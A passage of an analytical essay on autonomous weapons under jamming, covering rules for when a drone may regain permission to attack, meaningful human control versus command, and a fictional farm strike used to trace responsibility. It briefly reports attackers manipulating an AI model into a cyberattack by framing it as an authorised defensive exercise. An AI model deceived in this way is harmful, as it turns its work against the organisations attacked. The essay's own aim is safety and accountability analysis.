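
The argument fails near the hospital. The commander who set the ceiling judged the surroundings but has not seen the launcher, and so could not weigh the harm to patients against the advantage of this attack. A launcher about to fire on a town might justify a risk to patients that an abandoned one would not. A high rating doesn't solve this problem, because it only measures how well the drone recognises launchers.

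The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* also ties a machine's authority to a defined area and keeps responsibility with the commander. Its example of an order to find and destroy targets assumes intense fighting between major powers with no civilians present. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* would allow wide autonomy for gathering and sorting information but require immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. Under jamming, that rule would stop every attack that a person had not already approved. It protects civilians better than Carey's, but he considers the military disadvantage unacceptable.

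The more narrowly a commander limits a decision to open a cell, the closer it comes to approving a specific attack. Opening a cell for ten minutes so that a drone can make one attack on a launcher that a surveillance aircraft has just photographed there is nearly the same as approving that attack. A commander who opens fifty cells until evening, for any number of attacks on any military vehicle, is much further from approving each attack, even if the log records a name and a time for each cell. If the log also showed what the commander expected to find, when someone last looked and how long the commander spent on the decision, investigators could tell whether the commander had considered anything like the attack that followed.

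## When a machine that lost permission to attack may regain it

Carey's fail-safe keeps a drone in its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. Jamming can prevent anyone from doing so for the rest of the flight, even if the drone's navigation and sensors recover. In an August 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed a less rigid rule for delegated authority, the set of actions a machine may take without fresh human input. This authority would shrink as soon as the evidence behind it fails and return only after good evidence has built up.

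His example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. Its link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys degrade its view of its surroundings, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link returns for a few seconds. If the software handles recovery by reversing the steps it took when things failed, the returned link alone could restore full permission while the drone's view is still poor.

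### Permission that flickers

When evidence hovers around a threshold, small random changes can switch permission on and off repeatedly, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Thermostats would have the same problem if they switched the boiler on and off at a single threshold of 20 degrees, so they turn it on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Engineers call this use of a different threshold for each direction hysteresis.

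Suppose a drone scores its evidence for an attack from 0 to 100 every ten seconds. The table uses illustrative scores and thresholds to show when the drone may attack under three rules.

| Time | Score | Single threshold of 70 | Lost below 70, regained above 85 | Lost below 70, regained after three scores above 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 82 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 s | 74 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
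| 20 s | 68 | No | No | No |
| 30 s | 71 | Yes | No | No |
| 40 s | 69 | No | No | No |
| 50 s | 72 | Yes | No | No |
| 60 s | 67 | No | No | No |
| 70 s | 73 | Yes | No | No |
| 80 s | 78 | Yes | No | No |
| 90 s | 86 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 s | 88 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 110 s | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With a single threshold, the drone regains permission three times in under a minute. Under the other two rules it regains permission only once, 20 or 40 seconds after the single-threshold drone has stopped switching. Hysteresis causes this delay, and a moving target may be gone before the drone is allowed to attack again.

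### The four parts of the proposal

A force would first write down what must be true before a machine may take each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking a target, recommending an attack or carrying one out. The conditions might cover the health of the sensors, the identity of the target, the accuracy of the drone's position, the age of the information and whether an operator is available. Lawyers and commanders would review them before the weapon enters service. Each essential condition has to hold separately. The single score in the table would not guarantee this, because an excellent position estimate could raise the average even if the drone had not identified whose truck it was following.

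Under Oktenli's proposal, a machine loses permission to attack as soon as an essential condition fails. To regain it, the machine needs good evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, fresh operator input or some combination of these. Oktenli's rule of thumb is that one clean picture should not cancel out thirty seconds of corrupted ones. He sets no universal waiting time, because a drone near civilians and a short-range defence against a mass attack need different rules.

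Restored permission should also depend on the evidence that justified it. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a truck, the drone loses sight of it behind trees for 15 seconds, and then a similar truck appears on the same road. The approval covers only the first truck, so the drone needs evidence that this is the same one. Oktenli applies the same principle to changes in the drone's position estimate, software version and camera picture. Taken literally, the camera rule would make attacks impossible, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would cancel every permission within a thirtieth of a second. A workable version would check whether each new picture still supports the facts behind the approval.

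Designers of civilian software also have to deal with permissions that outlast the reasons for granting them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for networks of software agents, notes that withdrawing a permission may not take effect at once if the agent is disconnected. It therefore gives each permission an expiry time and recommends short-lived permissions and an online check for high-risk actions. A jammed drone can't make the online check, so it must rely on the expiry time alone. The design also prevents an agent from passing on more permission than it holds. Under this rule, if drone A has four minutes left to attack one launcher and hands the job to drone B, B may attack only that launcher and only within those four minutes, and it would still need good evidence of its own.

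Testers should try to make the machine regain permission too early, because opponents may try to influence recovery as well as cause the original loss. American rules already call for tests under realistic jamming and in degraded conditions, but according to Oktenli they do not yet make permission over time a standard measurement. He wants testers to plot what the machine is permitted to do throughout a simulated attack on its sensors and links. This could reveal faults that a count of wrong targets would miss. For example, a drone might wrongly regain permission for ten seconds and do no harm in the test only because nothing was in view.

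In an earlier Modern War Institute article (June 2026), Oktenli argued that a mechanism outside the AI system should enforce these permissions. He cited a cyberattack on about thirty organisations, disclosed in November 2025. The attackers got an AI model to do most of the work by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. If a system can be misled in this way, its own assessment of whether it has recovered is unreliable. But an external check doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty camera as the AI.

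### Five readings with one cause

How long the machine must wait depends on how much information each new reading adds. Suppose each reading has a 10% chance of showing "all clear" when conditions are still bad, and errors in different readings are independent.

Chance that n readings in a row are all false = 0.1ⁿ

The chance that any particular set of five readings is all wrong is 1 in 100,000, but a long outage contains many such sets. If the drone takes a reading every second, the chance of at least one false run of five is about 1 in 2,000 over a minute and about 3% over an hour. If the rule accepts a single reading instead, the chance of a false recovery within a minute is 99.8%.

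If a single cause, such as dirt on the lens, makes all five readings wrong together, the chance of a false "all clear" stays near 10%. Even a rare shared fault greatly increases the chance that all five are wrong. In the middle column below, a shared fault makes every reading from the first source false 1% of the time, and the remaining errors are independent. The last row adds a reading from a source that the fault does not affect and that also has a 10% chance of a false "all clear".

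| Evidence required | All errors independent | A shared fault 1% of the time | One cause for all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five in a row | 1 in 100,000 | About 1% | 10% |
| Twenty in a row | Almost zero | About 1% | 10% |
| Five in a row and one from an unrelated source | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 0.1% | 1% |

Requiring twenty good readings in a row instead of five gives almost no extra protection against a shared fault, but it delays genuine recoveries. If readings are correct 90% of the time once conditions have improved, getting five good ones in a row takes about 7 seconds on average, and getting twenty takes about 72 seconds.

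A short run of readings from one source is worth waiting for because it filters out random flicker. The drone should then wait for evidence that would probably look different if the first source were wrong. To check its position, it could compare the satellite signal with a landmark it recognises. To check a target, it could use a different kind of sensor or another drone's view from the other side. But two drones with the same recognition software may make the same mistake about the same vehicle, so a team made up of different kinds of machines has an advantage.

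The source of warnings matters more than their number, as a false alarm in September 1983 shows. A Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. All five warnings came from the same satellite system, which had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* credits Petrov's use of information beyond the computer's scope with averting nuclear war. Repeated readings from one source can mislead a drone regaining permission to attack in the same way, although the error may be a false "all clear" rather than a false alarm.

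### When an operator adds new evidence

Oktenli's proposal counts fresh operator input towards recovery, but an operator does not always add independent evidence. The operator may have information the drone lacks, for example that an observer has just seen civilians leave the area or that headquarters has cancelled the attack. An operator who sees only the drone's picture and its confidence score may simply repeat the drone's mistake. Oktenli warns in *Military AI confidence you cannot see* that oversight is turning into "accepting or rejecting a confidence score". Operators are especially likely to work this way just after an outage, when a queue of reconnected vehicles is waiting for them.

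A minimum decision time would address only part of this problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. Such a rule is easy to check and would stop the fastest automatic approvals. But looking at a bad picture for 5 seconds adds little independent evidence. After an outage, it would be more useful to show the operator what has changed since the last contact and which facts come from a source other than the drone.

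If the operator can add nothing and no independent evidence is available, the default in Oktenli's earlier article is that the machine pauses before an action with serious consequences and aborts if authorisation does not arrive in time.

### Whether jamming creates a safe zone

The obvious military objection is that an opponent who knows jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack will jam continuously, and everything under the jammer will be safe. Oktenli replies that leaving the weapon with full permission would not defeat the jamming, and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Instead, the machine should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. Its designers would decide before the mission which useful functions it keeps, as in this illustration:

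| Action | Link lost | Position uncertain | Camera picture unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to a designated waiting area | Keeps | Keeps, with wider safety margins | Keeps |
| Follow and record a target | Keeps | Keeps | Loses |
| Relay messages between other drones | Keeps, if it can still reach them | Keeps | Keeps |
| Attack the object an operator chose | Depends on the force's rule | Loses, if the attack has geographic limits | Loses |

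A drone that keeps only its harmless functions can follow a tank but not attack it, so the jammer has protected the tank from that drone. Following the tank is still useful, because the drone can pass on the tank's position when it regains contact, and another weapon may then attack. This helps less if the tank has fired and moved by then.

Oktenli replies more convincingly that some types of target could remain open to attack if several independent onboard sensors agree. A jammer would then still protect a truck in a town, but might not protect an isolated missile launcher. The safe zone would mostly cover targets that the drone couldn't identify reliably or that might have civilians nearby, where an attack without contact is most dangerous.

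How often a weapon loses its link also matters. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the American military to presume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity. A rule that forbids attacks whenever the link is down would then forbid them most of the time. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, wants machines that perceive, decide and act where neither satellite navigation nor human supervision is reliable. He warns against systems that "collapse the moment the battlefield cuts the cord". His warning is a good reason to let machines take some actions without a working link, but it does little to justify letting a drone attack when its own sensors can't identify the target, because such a weapon isn't effective either.

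Oktenli's proposal requires a declared process but leaves the details to each force. With the Ukrainian lock-on drones, for example, a force could require a working link to finish an attack on the object the pilot chose, in which case a jammer next to the object can protect it. The force could instead let the drone continue as long as it has a clear picture of the object. Both rules would comply, so the proposal would not stop a force from setting very weak conditions, but reviewers could see those conditions before anyone used the weapon.

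Defaulting to inaction is also wrong for some defensive weapons. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 9 kilometres in 30 seconds, so a ship's gun that had to wait that long for steady evidence might never fire. The crew can die if the gun holds its fire, and its target is an incoming object with nobody aboard. A shorter wait is reasonable for such a gun, but a drone looking for trucks shouldn't be allowed one.

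### Who has adopted such a rule

No armed force appears to have published a trial or standard with a recovery rule like Oktenli's, and his article reports no trial. The closest military proposals deal mainly with taking permission away.

An essay in the US Army's journal *Military Review* discusses how to fit autonomous weapons into the way the army selects targets. As Oktenli summarises it, commanders should build their target selection standards and attack guidance into the weapon's software, supervise the weapon continuously, and withdraw its authority when it becomes less reliable or conditions change. Target selection standards set how accurate and timely information about a target must be before the army attacks it, so soldiers are familiar with stating the required evidence in advance. But continuous supervision ends when jamming cuts the link, so the weapon needs a rule for withdrawing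 its own authority. Oktenli adds that rule and a second one for restoring the authority.

A January 2026 monograph from the US Army War College Press argues that American policy should not "fixate on what an operator can or cannot do" after activating an autonomous weapon, and should define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process. A recovery rule is compatible with this view, because people exercise judgment when they write and approve its conditions. The advice would become risky if it led a force to neglect what happens after activation, when the weapon applies those conditions.

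Among bills in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, comes closest to a rule for restoring permission to attack. If a weapon can't complete an attack within its limits, it must stop. Preparations for the attack can't restart until an operator and a commander have evaluated the problem, identified what went wrong and recommended changes. The bill also revives the clause that the Pentagon dropped in 2023, which bars new targets after a loss of contact, and applies it to autonomous weapons as well.

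This is stricter than Oktenli's proposal in one respect, because better sensor evidence could never replace the human evaluation. The bill is less clear about a drone that stays within its limits but briefly loses its evidence. It forbids a weapon from expanding its permitted actions without explicit human authorisation. If a drone's permission shrinks to watching and then returns to attacking, a lawyer could call that an expansion or argue that the drone is only returning to what its commander originally allowed. A definition of recovery would settle the question.

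Allied forces must also make different national rules work together. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), also by Oktenli, notes that the Australian, British and American navies have shown they can control one another's autonomous craft. It proposes a common procedure for halting any ally's system and a public profile of what each country's machines may do. The profiles cover when a machine must ask a human and how to recall it, but not when it may resume. Two allied drones could therefore stop together after the same outage and regain permission to attack at different times, which could surprise the commander of both.

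*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for business software, uses hysteresis to keep a system's level of autonomy stable. When a disconnected component returns, the system checks the changes that component made offline before accepting them. An armed drone could at least report what it did during an outage before regaining permission to attack, although checking the report would not undo an attack.

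Factories already follow a simpler rule. The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 says that releasing an emergency stop must not restart a machine, only make a restart possible, so somebody has to restart it deliberately. This works well for a factory press because a person is usually nearby and a stopped press rarely endangers anyone. A force could apply the same rule to a drone over a town and accept that it won't attack again until an operator contacts it and restores permission. Over a remote missile site, waiting for an operator is a greater military disadvantage and protects fewer people.

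Armed forces could test recovery rules cheaply before choosing one by replaying sensor and link recordings from earlier flights under jamming. They could apply each rule to the same recordings, count how often it restored permission while conditions were still bad, and measure how long it delayed restoring permission after conditions had improved. The recordings would have to include cases where one fault affected several sensors. Otherwise, a rule that only waits for more readings would look much safer than it is.

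## Control or command: what the human role should be called and what it requires

People decide on maps, timers and recovery rules before a machine loses contact. In April 2026 four researchers in Australia argued in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) that "control" is the wrong word for that role. They propose that armed forces aim for meaningful human command instead, roughly as a general commands a brigade that is out of sight. Their argument implies that a weapon nobody can reach may still be under proper human authority. If that is wrong, calling the role "command" would make a real loss of control sound acceptable.

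### An attack on a farm

An invented case makes the competing theories easier to compare. A commander gives an order to destroy a rocket launcher parked at a farm before it fires on a nearby town, and to avoid harming civilians. The order is valid from 14:00 to 14:30. At 13:45 an analyst correctly reports that the family who live at the farm have left.

At 14:00 an operator launches a search drone and an attack drone from different makers. The search drone finds the launcher and sends its position to the attack drone. At 14:10 jamming cuts both drones off from the operator, though they can still reach each other. At 14:15 the family comes back to fetch its animals. The search drone detects people beside the launcher and sends the operator a warning, as its maker intended, but it never arrives. The attack drone can't recognise people, and the engineer who connected the two drones set them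 up to share targets but not warnings. At 14:20 the attack drone destroys the launcher and kills two of the family.

Nothing broke, and everyone did the job they were given. The launcher was not yet ready to fire, and the commander would have called off the attack if the warning had arrived.

### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. The operator need not steer the machine, but must know enough about what it is doing, be able to make decisions and have a way to intervene. By this definition, human control at the farm ended at 14:10.

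Critics of constant human control argue that it defeats the purpose of autonomy. Waiting for a person slows down a machine that the army bought for its speed, and a permanent communications link gives an opponent something to jam. Armies also assign responsibility through a chain of command, in which a colonel answers for a captain's work without watching all of it.

Their alternative comes from mission command, which Western armies trace to nineteenth-century Prussia. The commander decides what to achieve and why, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves the method to the subordinate. When the subordinate is a machine, most of the work comes before launch. Engineers must turn the order into a form the machine can process, testers must certify how it behaves within set bounds, and commanders must train with it until they know its limits. The machine must restate the order so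 that the commander can correct a misreading, recognize which events require it to request guidance, and keep a record that people can check.

The phrase "meaningful human command" is a little older. Hepworth and colleagues credit it to a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives" for weapons. These resemble the directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. The comparison suits jamming well, except that a doctor reads the patient's directive and may notice that it doesn't fit the case.

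The main example in the 2026 paper is a fictional driverless vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses the one that balances speed and cover. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the news arrives partway through.

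On an hour's journey, the limit would be 3 minutes and the detour 4 minutes 12 seconds. The vehicle exceeded its limit by little more than a minute to save a life, and most commanders would be pleased with it. The same initiative would be alarming in a weapon. If the attack drone had not found the launcher by 14:30, it could likewise have treated the time limit as a detail, less important than the purpose of protecting the town. A commander can approve a detour that is already under way, but an explosion has to be approved beforehand. Current American policy would require the drone to stop at 14:30. Hepworth and colleagues want their idea to cover all military AI, including weapons, so they need to define initiative in a way that never lets a machine extend its own permission to attack.

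Hepworth and colleagues also rely too heavily on this story. A 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker found that machines could only partly meet four principles of mission command: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four ratings to "yes", partly because of what their fictional vehicle does. But the vehicle interprets its commander correctly only in a story, which doesn't show that a real machine would.

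### Commander's intent for machines

Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use, describes commander's intent as a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. It matters most when the original plan no longer fits. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge so that a convoy can cross, and the radios fail. If the lieutenant then sees the convoy heading for another bridge, he or she should go and hold that one. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* recommends that separated units use this kind of shared understanding to coordinate during a communications blackout.

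In *Commander's Intent for Machines*, an article for the Modern War Institute, Corbett (2025) proposes giving uncrewed systems a version of commander's intent. He points out that current systems need a rigid mission plan and can't change their tasks without a person's input when the mission changes. Under his proposal, the human would supply the end state and the key tasks, and AI would turn this intent into tasks the machine can carry out. The machine could then work out new steps during a communications outage.

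At the farm, this would help if the launcher had moved to a barn 300 metres away. A drone with a fixed plan would find an empty yard and return, while one given the commander's intent could search nearby for the launcher. The family's return is harder. The order has two aims, protecting the town and sparing civilians, but doesn't rank them. Waiting is clearly right while the launcher isn't ready to fire. If it were two minutes from firing on a crowded square, the commander might decide differently, and a machine would need more than a statement of purpose to act as the commander would.

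INSS objects that current systems cannot accurately interpret intent or give moral weight to consequences, so people must be able to intervene at every level. The claim about interpreting intent may stop being true, because AI is improving quickly. But better interpretation would not have saved the family, because the attack drone never received the information it needed.

A practical safeguard already exists for human subordinates. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe two kinds of briefing. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry it out and what they will do about the risks. A commander could ask the drones for the same briefings, including what they would do if people appeared beside the launcher. Asked separately, each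 drone might give a reassuring answer. The search drone would warn the operator, and the attack drone would hit only a launcher. The commander would find the fault only by putting the question to both drones together and adding that the operator was out of reach.

A related proposal, SYNTHComm, would build the commander's intent and operational limits into the software. *Synthesized Command & Control* presents this as an alternative to occasional human intervention because the limits apply throughout the mission. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) adds that stopping a machine to ask for input slows it down and gives the person only "a narrow set of options". That is a fair criticism of rushed approvals, but a limit against firing near people would have saved the family only if the attack drone could have detected them or received the warning.

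### Theories of control and the cut link

Some defenders of human control define it more broadly than Hepworth and colleagues do when they reject it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for control, neither of which includes a communications link. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting or holding back. The second, tracing, is that its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

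The farm attack fails the tracking condition because the family's presence was a decisive reason to stop and the two drones together did not respond to it. The attack would still have failed this condition with a perfect link if a busy operator had overlooked the warning. It also fails the tracing condition, though less obviously, because no single person understood enough about both the situation and the messaging system. The commander understood the situation but did not know that the attack drone could not receive warnings, while the engineer knew how the messages worked but knew nothing about the farm.

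Under this theory, a weapon can therefore be under control when nobody can communicate with it, and out of control when somebody can. That is a strength, but the theory is hard to apply before launch because no list of human reasons is ever complete. Testers could at least check the obvious reasons by putting dummies beside a launcher, cutting the link and seeing whether the drones hold fire.

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini prefer graded rules. They want people to prevent failures from harming civilians, remain answerable for crimes, and make the moral decision when lives are at stake. How much human involvement this takes depends on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. They adapt a five-level scale of human involvement, and a lost link affects each level differently.

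| Level | Who decides | If the link drops before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | It can continue if the person has already done both |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | It can continue if the person has already chosen |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | No attack unless the approval has arrived |
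| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | It becomes level 5 |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | No change |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions. Level 4 might be acceptable for weapons that only defend against incoming objects. Level 3 might be acceptable for targets planned in advance, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 5 would count as meaningful control only if the area and time were so tightly limited that a person still reliably chose the target.

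At level 3, the attack drone would have needed a final confirmation at 14:20. Without a link it could not have attacked, so the family would have lived and the launcher would have survived to threaten the town. But the commander had chosen this launcher, and Amoroso and Tamburrini put a missile that homes in on a preselected target at level 1. If officers classed the drones the same way, the attack could go ahead. The graded rules are clear under jamming, but the result depends largely on who assigns the level.

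Armed forces have sometimes insisted on a higher level of human control. The first version of Britain's Brimstone missile had to find its own targets. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target by laser.

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to combine the many competing lists. He collected statements from states, campaigners and scholars published between 2013 and 2021 and arranged what they had in common in the order in which an army plans an attack. His framework has five parts:

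- awareness of the weapon, its surroundings and how the two will interact
- weaponeering, the decision to use this weapon or reject it
- context control, meaning limits on the weapon, the area and the time
- predictability
- accountability

A live link belongs to the third part, and it is the one element that some of Kwik's sources actively reject as a requirement. He leaves that dispute open. The rest of his framework centres on the person who decides to deploy the weapon, so most of it still applies when the link is cut. The framework also covers jamming in advance, because awareness includes knowing what the enemy's countermeasures may do to the weapon. A commander who expects jamming at the farm should therefore ask what each drone does without an operator. If the answer is unclear, the commander can set tighter limits or choose another weapon.

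Kwik argues that accountability follows once the earlier parts are in place, because the commander then had the necessary knowledge and caused the result by deploying the weapon. This is convincing if the commander knew that the search drone's warnings went only to the operator. If nobody had told the commander this, he or she lacked the necessary knowledge and is at fault only if a reasonable officer would have asked.

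Madison and colleagues apply another list, by Boutin and Woodcock, to how the US Army commands people. Each item corresponds to a familiar military practice.

| What control requires | Existing army practice | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the system works in its surroundings | Confirmation briefings and back briefs | Remains, but grows out of date |
| Evaluating and monitoring reliability | Reports, reconnaissance and shared maps | Stops |
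| A system that people can use and maintain | Staff exercises | Remains, if people have practised without the link |
| Explicit rules of use and engagement | Rules that military lawyers review | Remain |
| Precise objectives, targets and restrictions | Written orders and decision templates | Remain |
| Human judgement about the law | Training in the law of armed conflict | Only judgements already made |

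In their view, these practices give commanders acceptable though not absolute control over human units. This supports Hepworth and colleagues in one respect, because armies have never demanded constant contact with their own soldiers. But the historical failures that Madison and colleagues describe give both sides reason for caution. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without meeting face to face, and an American aircraft attacked Marines by mistake. At Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2015, American forces bombed a hospital and killed 42 people after poor intelligence and communication. People were in charge of the weapons in both cases, so a human in the loop does not guarantee that such attacks will be prevented, and a shared purpose did not make up for false information.

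### What a soldier can do after the order

Command works with soldiers partly because they can use their own judgment and be held responsible for their actions. A sergeant sent to the farm would probably notice the family without being told to look for one, and might doubt that the analyst's report was still true, delay the attack or refuse to carry it out. If the sergeant knowingly killed the family, a court could punish the sergeant as well as anyone who had ordered the killing. A drone can receive the same statement of intent, but nobody can blame or punish it, so sending a drone instead of a sergeant leaves one fewer person to answer for the attack.

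Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this, conceding that a commander can have confidence in a machine's performance but that trust between them can't be mutual. They also warn that people may read too much into a machine's behaviour. Soldiers might believe, for example, that a supply vehicle is loyal to their sergeant when a software quirk makes it follow the most familiar signal. Yet they would give robots the equivalent of a rank, to mark what a robot is suited for and how information flows to it. Ranks and orders could encourage the mistake Hepworth and colleagues warn about, because soldiers associate both with someone who can be held to account.

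Planning is also a poor substitute for judgement when things change. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to a Dutch proposal to treat control during planning as sufficient. They accept the proposal for known military targets in fixed places, but not for targets that turn up later. The farm example suggests that control during planning may not be enough even for fixed targets. The launcher was a known target that never moved, but the attack went wrong because of who arrived beside it.

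Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, go further and object to autonomous weapons even if they might obey the law better than soldiers do. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. One of their examples is George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War and once declined to shoot an enemy soldier running along a trench while holding up his trousers, though killing him would have been lawful. They value the freedom not to fire, whatever the reason, as part of human dignity for both the soldier and the target. They fear that autonomous weapons would constantly use all the force the law permits, whereas soldiers use it selectively.

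Suppose the family stays away from the farm, but the launcher's crew are washing at a trough when the drone arrives. An attack would still be lawful. A soldier might wait until they had finished, or destroy the launcher after they had walked away, but the attack drone would strike at once. Shany and Shereshevsky look for human control in the targeting decision itself and exclude anything people did before the engagement began. On a strict reading, nobody had meaningful control at the farm after 14:10, although the commander had chosen the launcher.

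Shany and Shereshevsky are more cautious about whether the law already requires such control. The law of war has no explicit rule on it, though its general principle of humanity offers some support. They find more support in human rights law. In 2019 the UN's Human Rights Committee advised states not to use autonomous weapons unless they had established that doing so respects the right to life. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that states may not accept this approach.

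They also add two caveats to the moral argument. It could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, and it would weaken if designers built machines that sometimes held fire when the law allowed them to shoot. They also need to account for soldiers who are angry, frightened or cruel, because a person who is free to spare someone without giving a reason is also free to do more harm than the order required. So the freedom to refuse is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions about killing, but it doesn't show that fewer people would die.

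### Shells and missiles that nobody can recall

The most common reply to the view that control requires a continuous link is that nobody can recall a shell, or many missiles, after firing. A gunner 20 kilometres away can't see a reason to spare someone at the target, and couldn't stop a shell already in the air if he did. If artillery can be under meaningful human control, a continuous link can't be essential to it.

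This reply succeeds against anyone who demands control until impact. It also shows that the age of the information can matter more than the type of weapon, since a shell fired at 14:19 on the analyst's 13:45 report would have killed the same two people.

But unlike an artillery shell, the search drone could detect the family, and it did so five minutes before the strike. No one had provided a way to use that information when the operator was out of reach. An army that adds sensors to a weapon gains chances to avoid killing civilians, and it is at fault if it builds the weapon in a way that wastes them. The comparison with artillery also fits a drone sent against one launcher much better than one allowed to search for any launcher all afternoon, because a gunner knows where the shell will land.

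Another reply is that the power to refuse moves earlier. For Kwik, the most powerful form of control is the choice of whether to use a weapon at all, and a commander can decline to launch. The operator and the analyst can object too. But they all have to refuse or object before the family returns or the crew start washing, and fewer people can do so when one operator replaces a platoon.

Hepworth and colleagues respond to the worry about blame by arguing that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people design, approve and launch every weapon. But proving that people made decisions doesn't settle whether any of them deserves blame for the deaths at the farm. The people in that chain are easy to list, but it is much harder to find one who did something wrong.

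Together, these replies show that human control doesn't always need a communications link, but not that a statement of intent can replace a soldier's judgment. Decisions made before launch can be enough when the target is specific, the information is recent and little can change before impact. Under those conditions, "command" is a reasonable name for what the human does. The term becomes misleading when a machine has to deal with events that a human subordinate would have been expected to judge.

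### Many people, one outcome

A mixed system makes responsibility harder to assign because many people shape an attack that none of them chose as a whole. Some writers treat this as normal. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) describes five patterns of control, which vary with the setting and with the abilities of the people and machines available. Abbass later co-wrote the paper on meaningful human command. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar approach, in which several people may exercise control at different moments and control emerges from how the whole team interacts. People, not machines, must make all the moral decisions.

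If control can emerge from a team, a lack of control can too. At the farm, no person made the decision that mattered morally, which was whether to attack with a family beside the launcher. The analyst, operator, engineer and commander had each dealt with a different question.

Small risks also add up. Suppose four people each make a judgement that has a 3% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent.

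Chance that at least one is wrong = 1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11%

Each of them might accept a 3% risk, but a commander might well refuse to launch if the combined risk were 11%. With ten such judgements, the combined risk rises to about 26%. Unless someone is responsible for checking the total, a series of sensible decisions can lead to an attack that no reasonable person would have approved.

That is a strong argument for making one commander answer for the launch, as The Cipher Brief proposes. Sole responsibility gives that commander a reason to ask awkward questions. But punishing commanders for faults that nobody could have expected them to discover would be unfair, and in criminal law it is often impossible.

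Different versions of the farm attack test the idea. In one, the engineer's manual states that the attack drone can't receive warnings from the search drone, and the commander has read it and expects jamming. The commander is then responsible for sending the pair to a place where a family might return. In another, the engineer knows about the problem but leaves it out of the manual. Most of the blame then falls on the engineer, and on the maker if it encouraged the omission, but the commander still has to explain the launch.

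In the third version, nobody knows, because each maker tested its own drone properly but no one tested the two together without an operator. Dividing the blame among everyone involved would leave each with a share too small to matter. Blaming only the commander would punish someone for trusting equipment the army had issued. Whoever allowed the untested pair into service should answer for it, but in many armies it may be unclear who that was.

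Several people can therefore share responsibility if each answers fully for their own separate decisions, and one person's guilt need not reduce another's. Dividing responsibility for a single decision is unsafe, because nobody in particular then owns the decision to launch. Kwik's framework fits this reasonably well. It centres on the person who deploys the weapon, but he accepts that design and procurement also matter and that accountability may have to extend to the organisations behind the weapon.

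A state may owe compensation for an unlawful attack even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini insist that compensation can't replace criminal responsibility, because paying for damage and condemning a wrongful act serve different purposes. The family should be paid in all three versions, but payment alone would give nobody a personal reason to find the missing message before the next attack.

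For a mixed force, the most useful addition would be a named officer who answers for how the machines behave together, with and without their links. Hepworth and colleagues expect a chain of command to provide accountability, but a commander in the field may receive drones that engineers in another organisation connected months earlier. The named officer would have to test the drones together and tell commanders plainly what the drones can't do when they lose contact with the operator. At the farm, one trial with the link cut and a few dummies beside a launcher would probably have revealed the fault.
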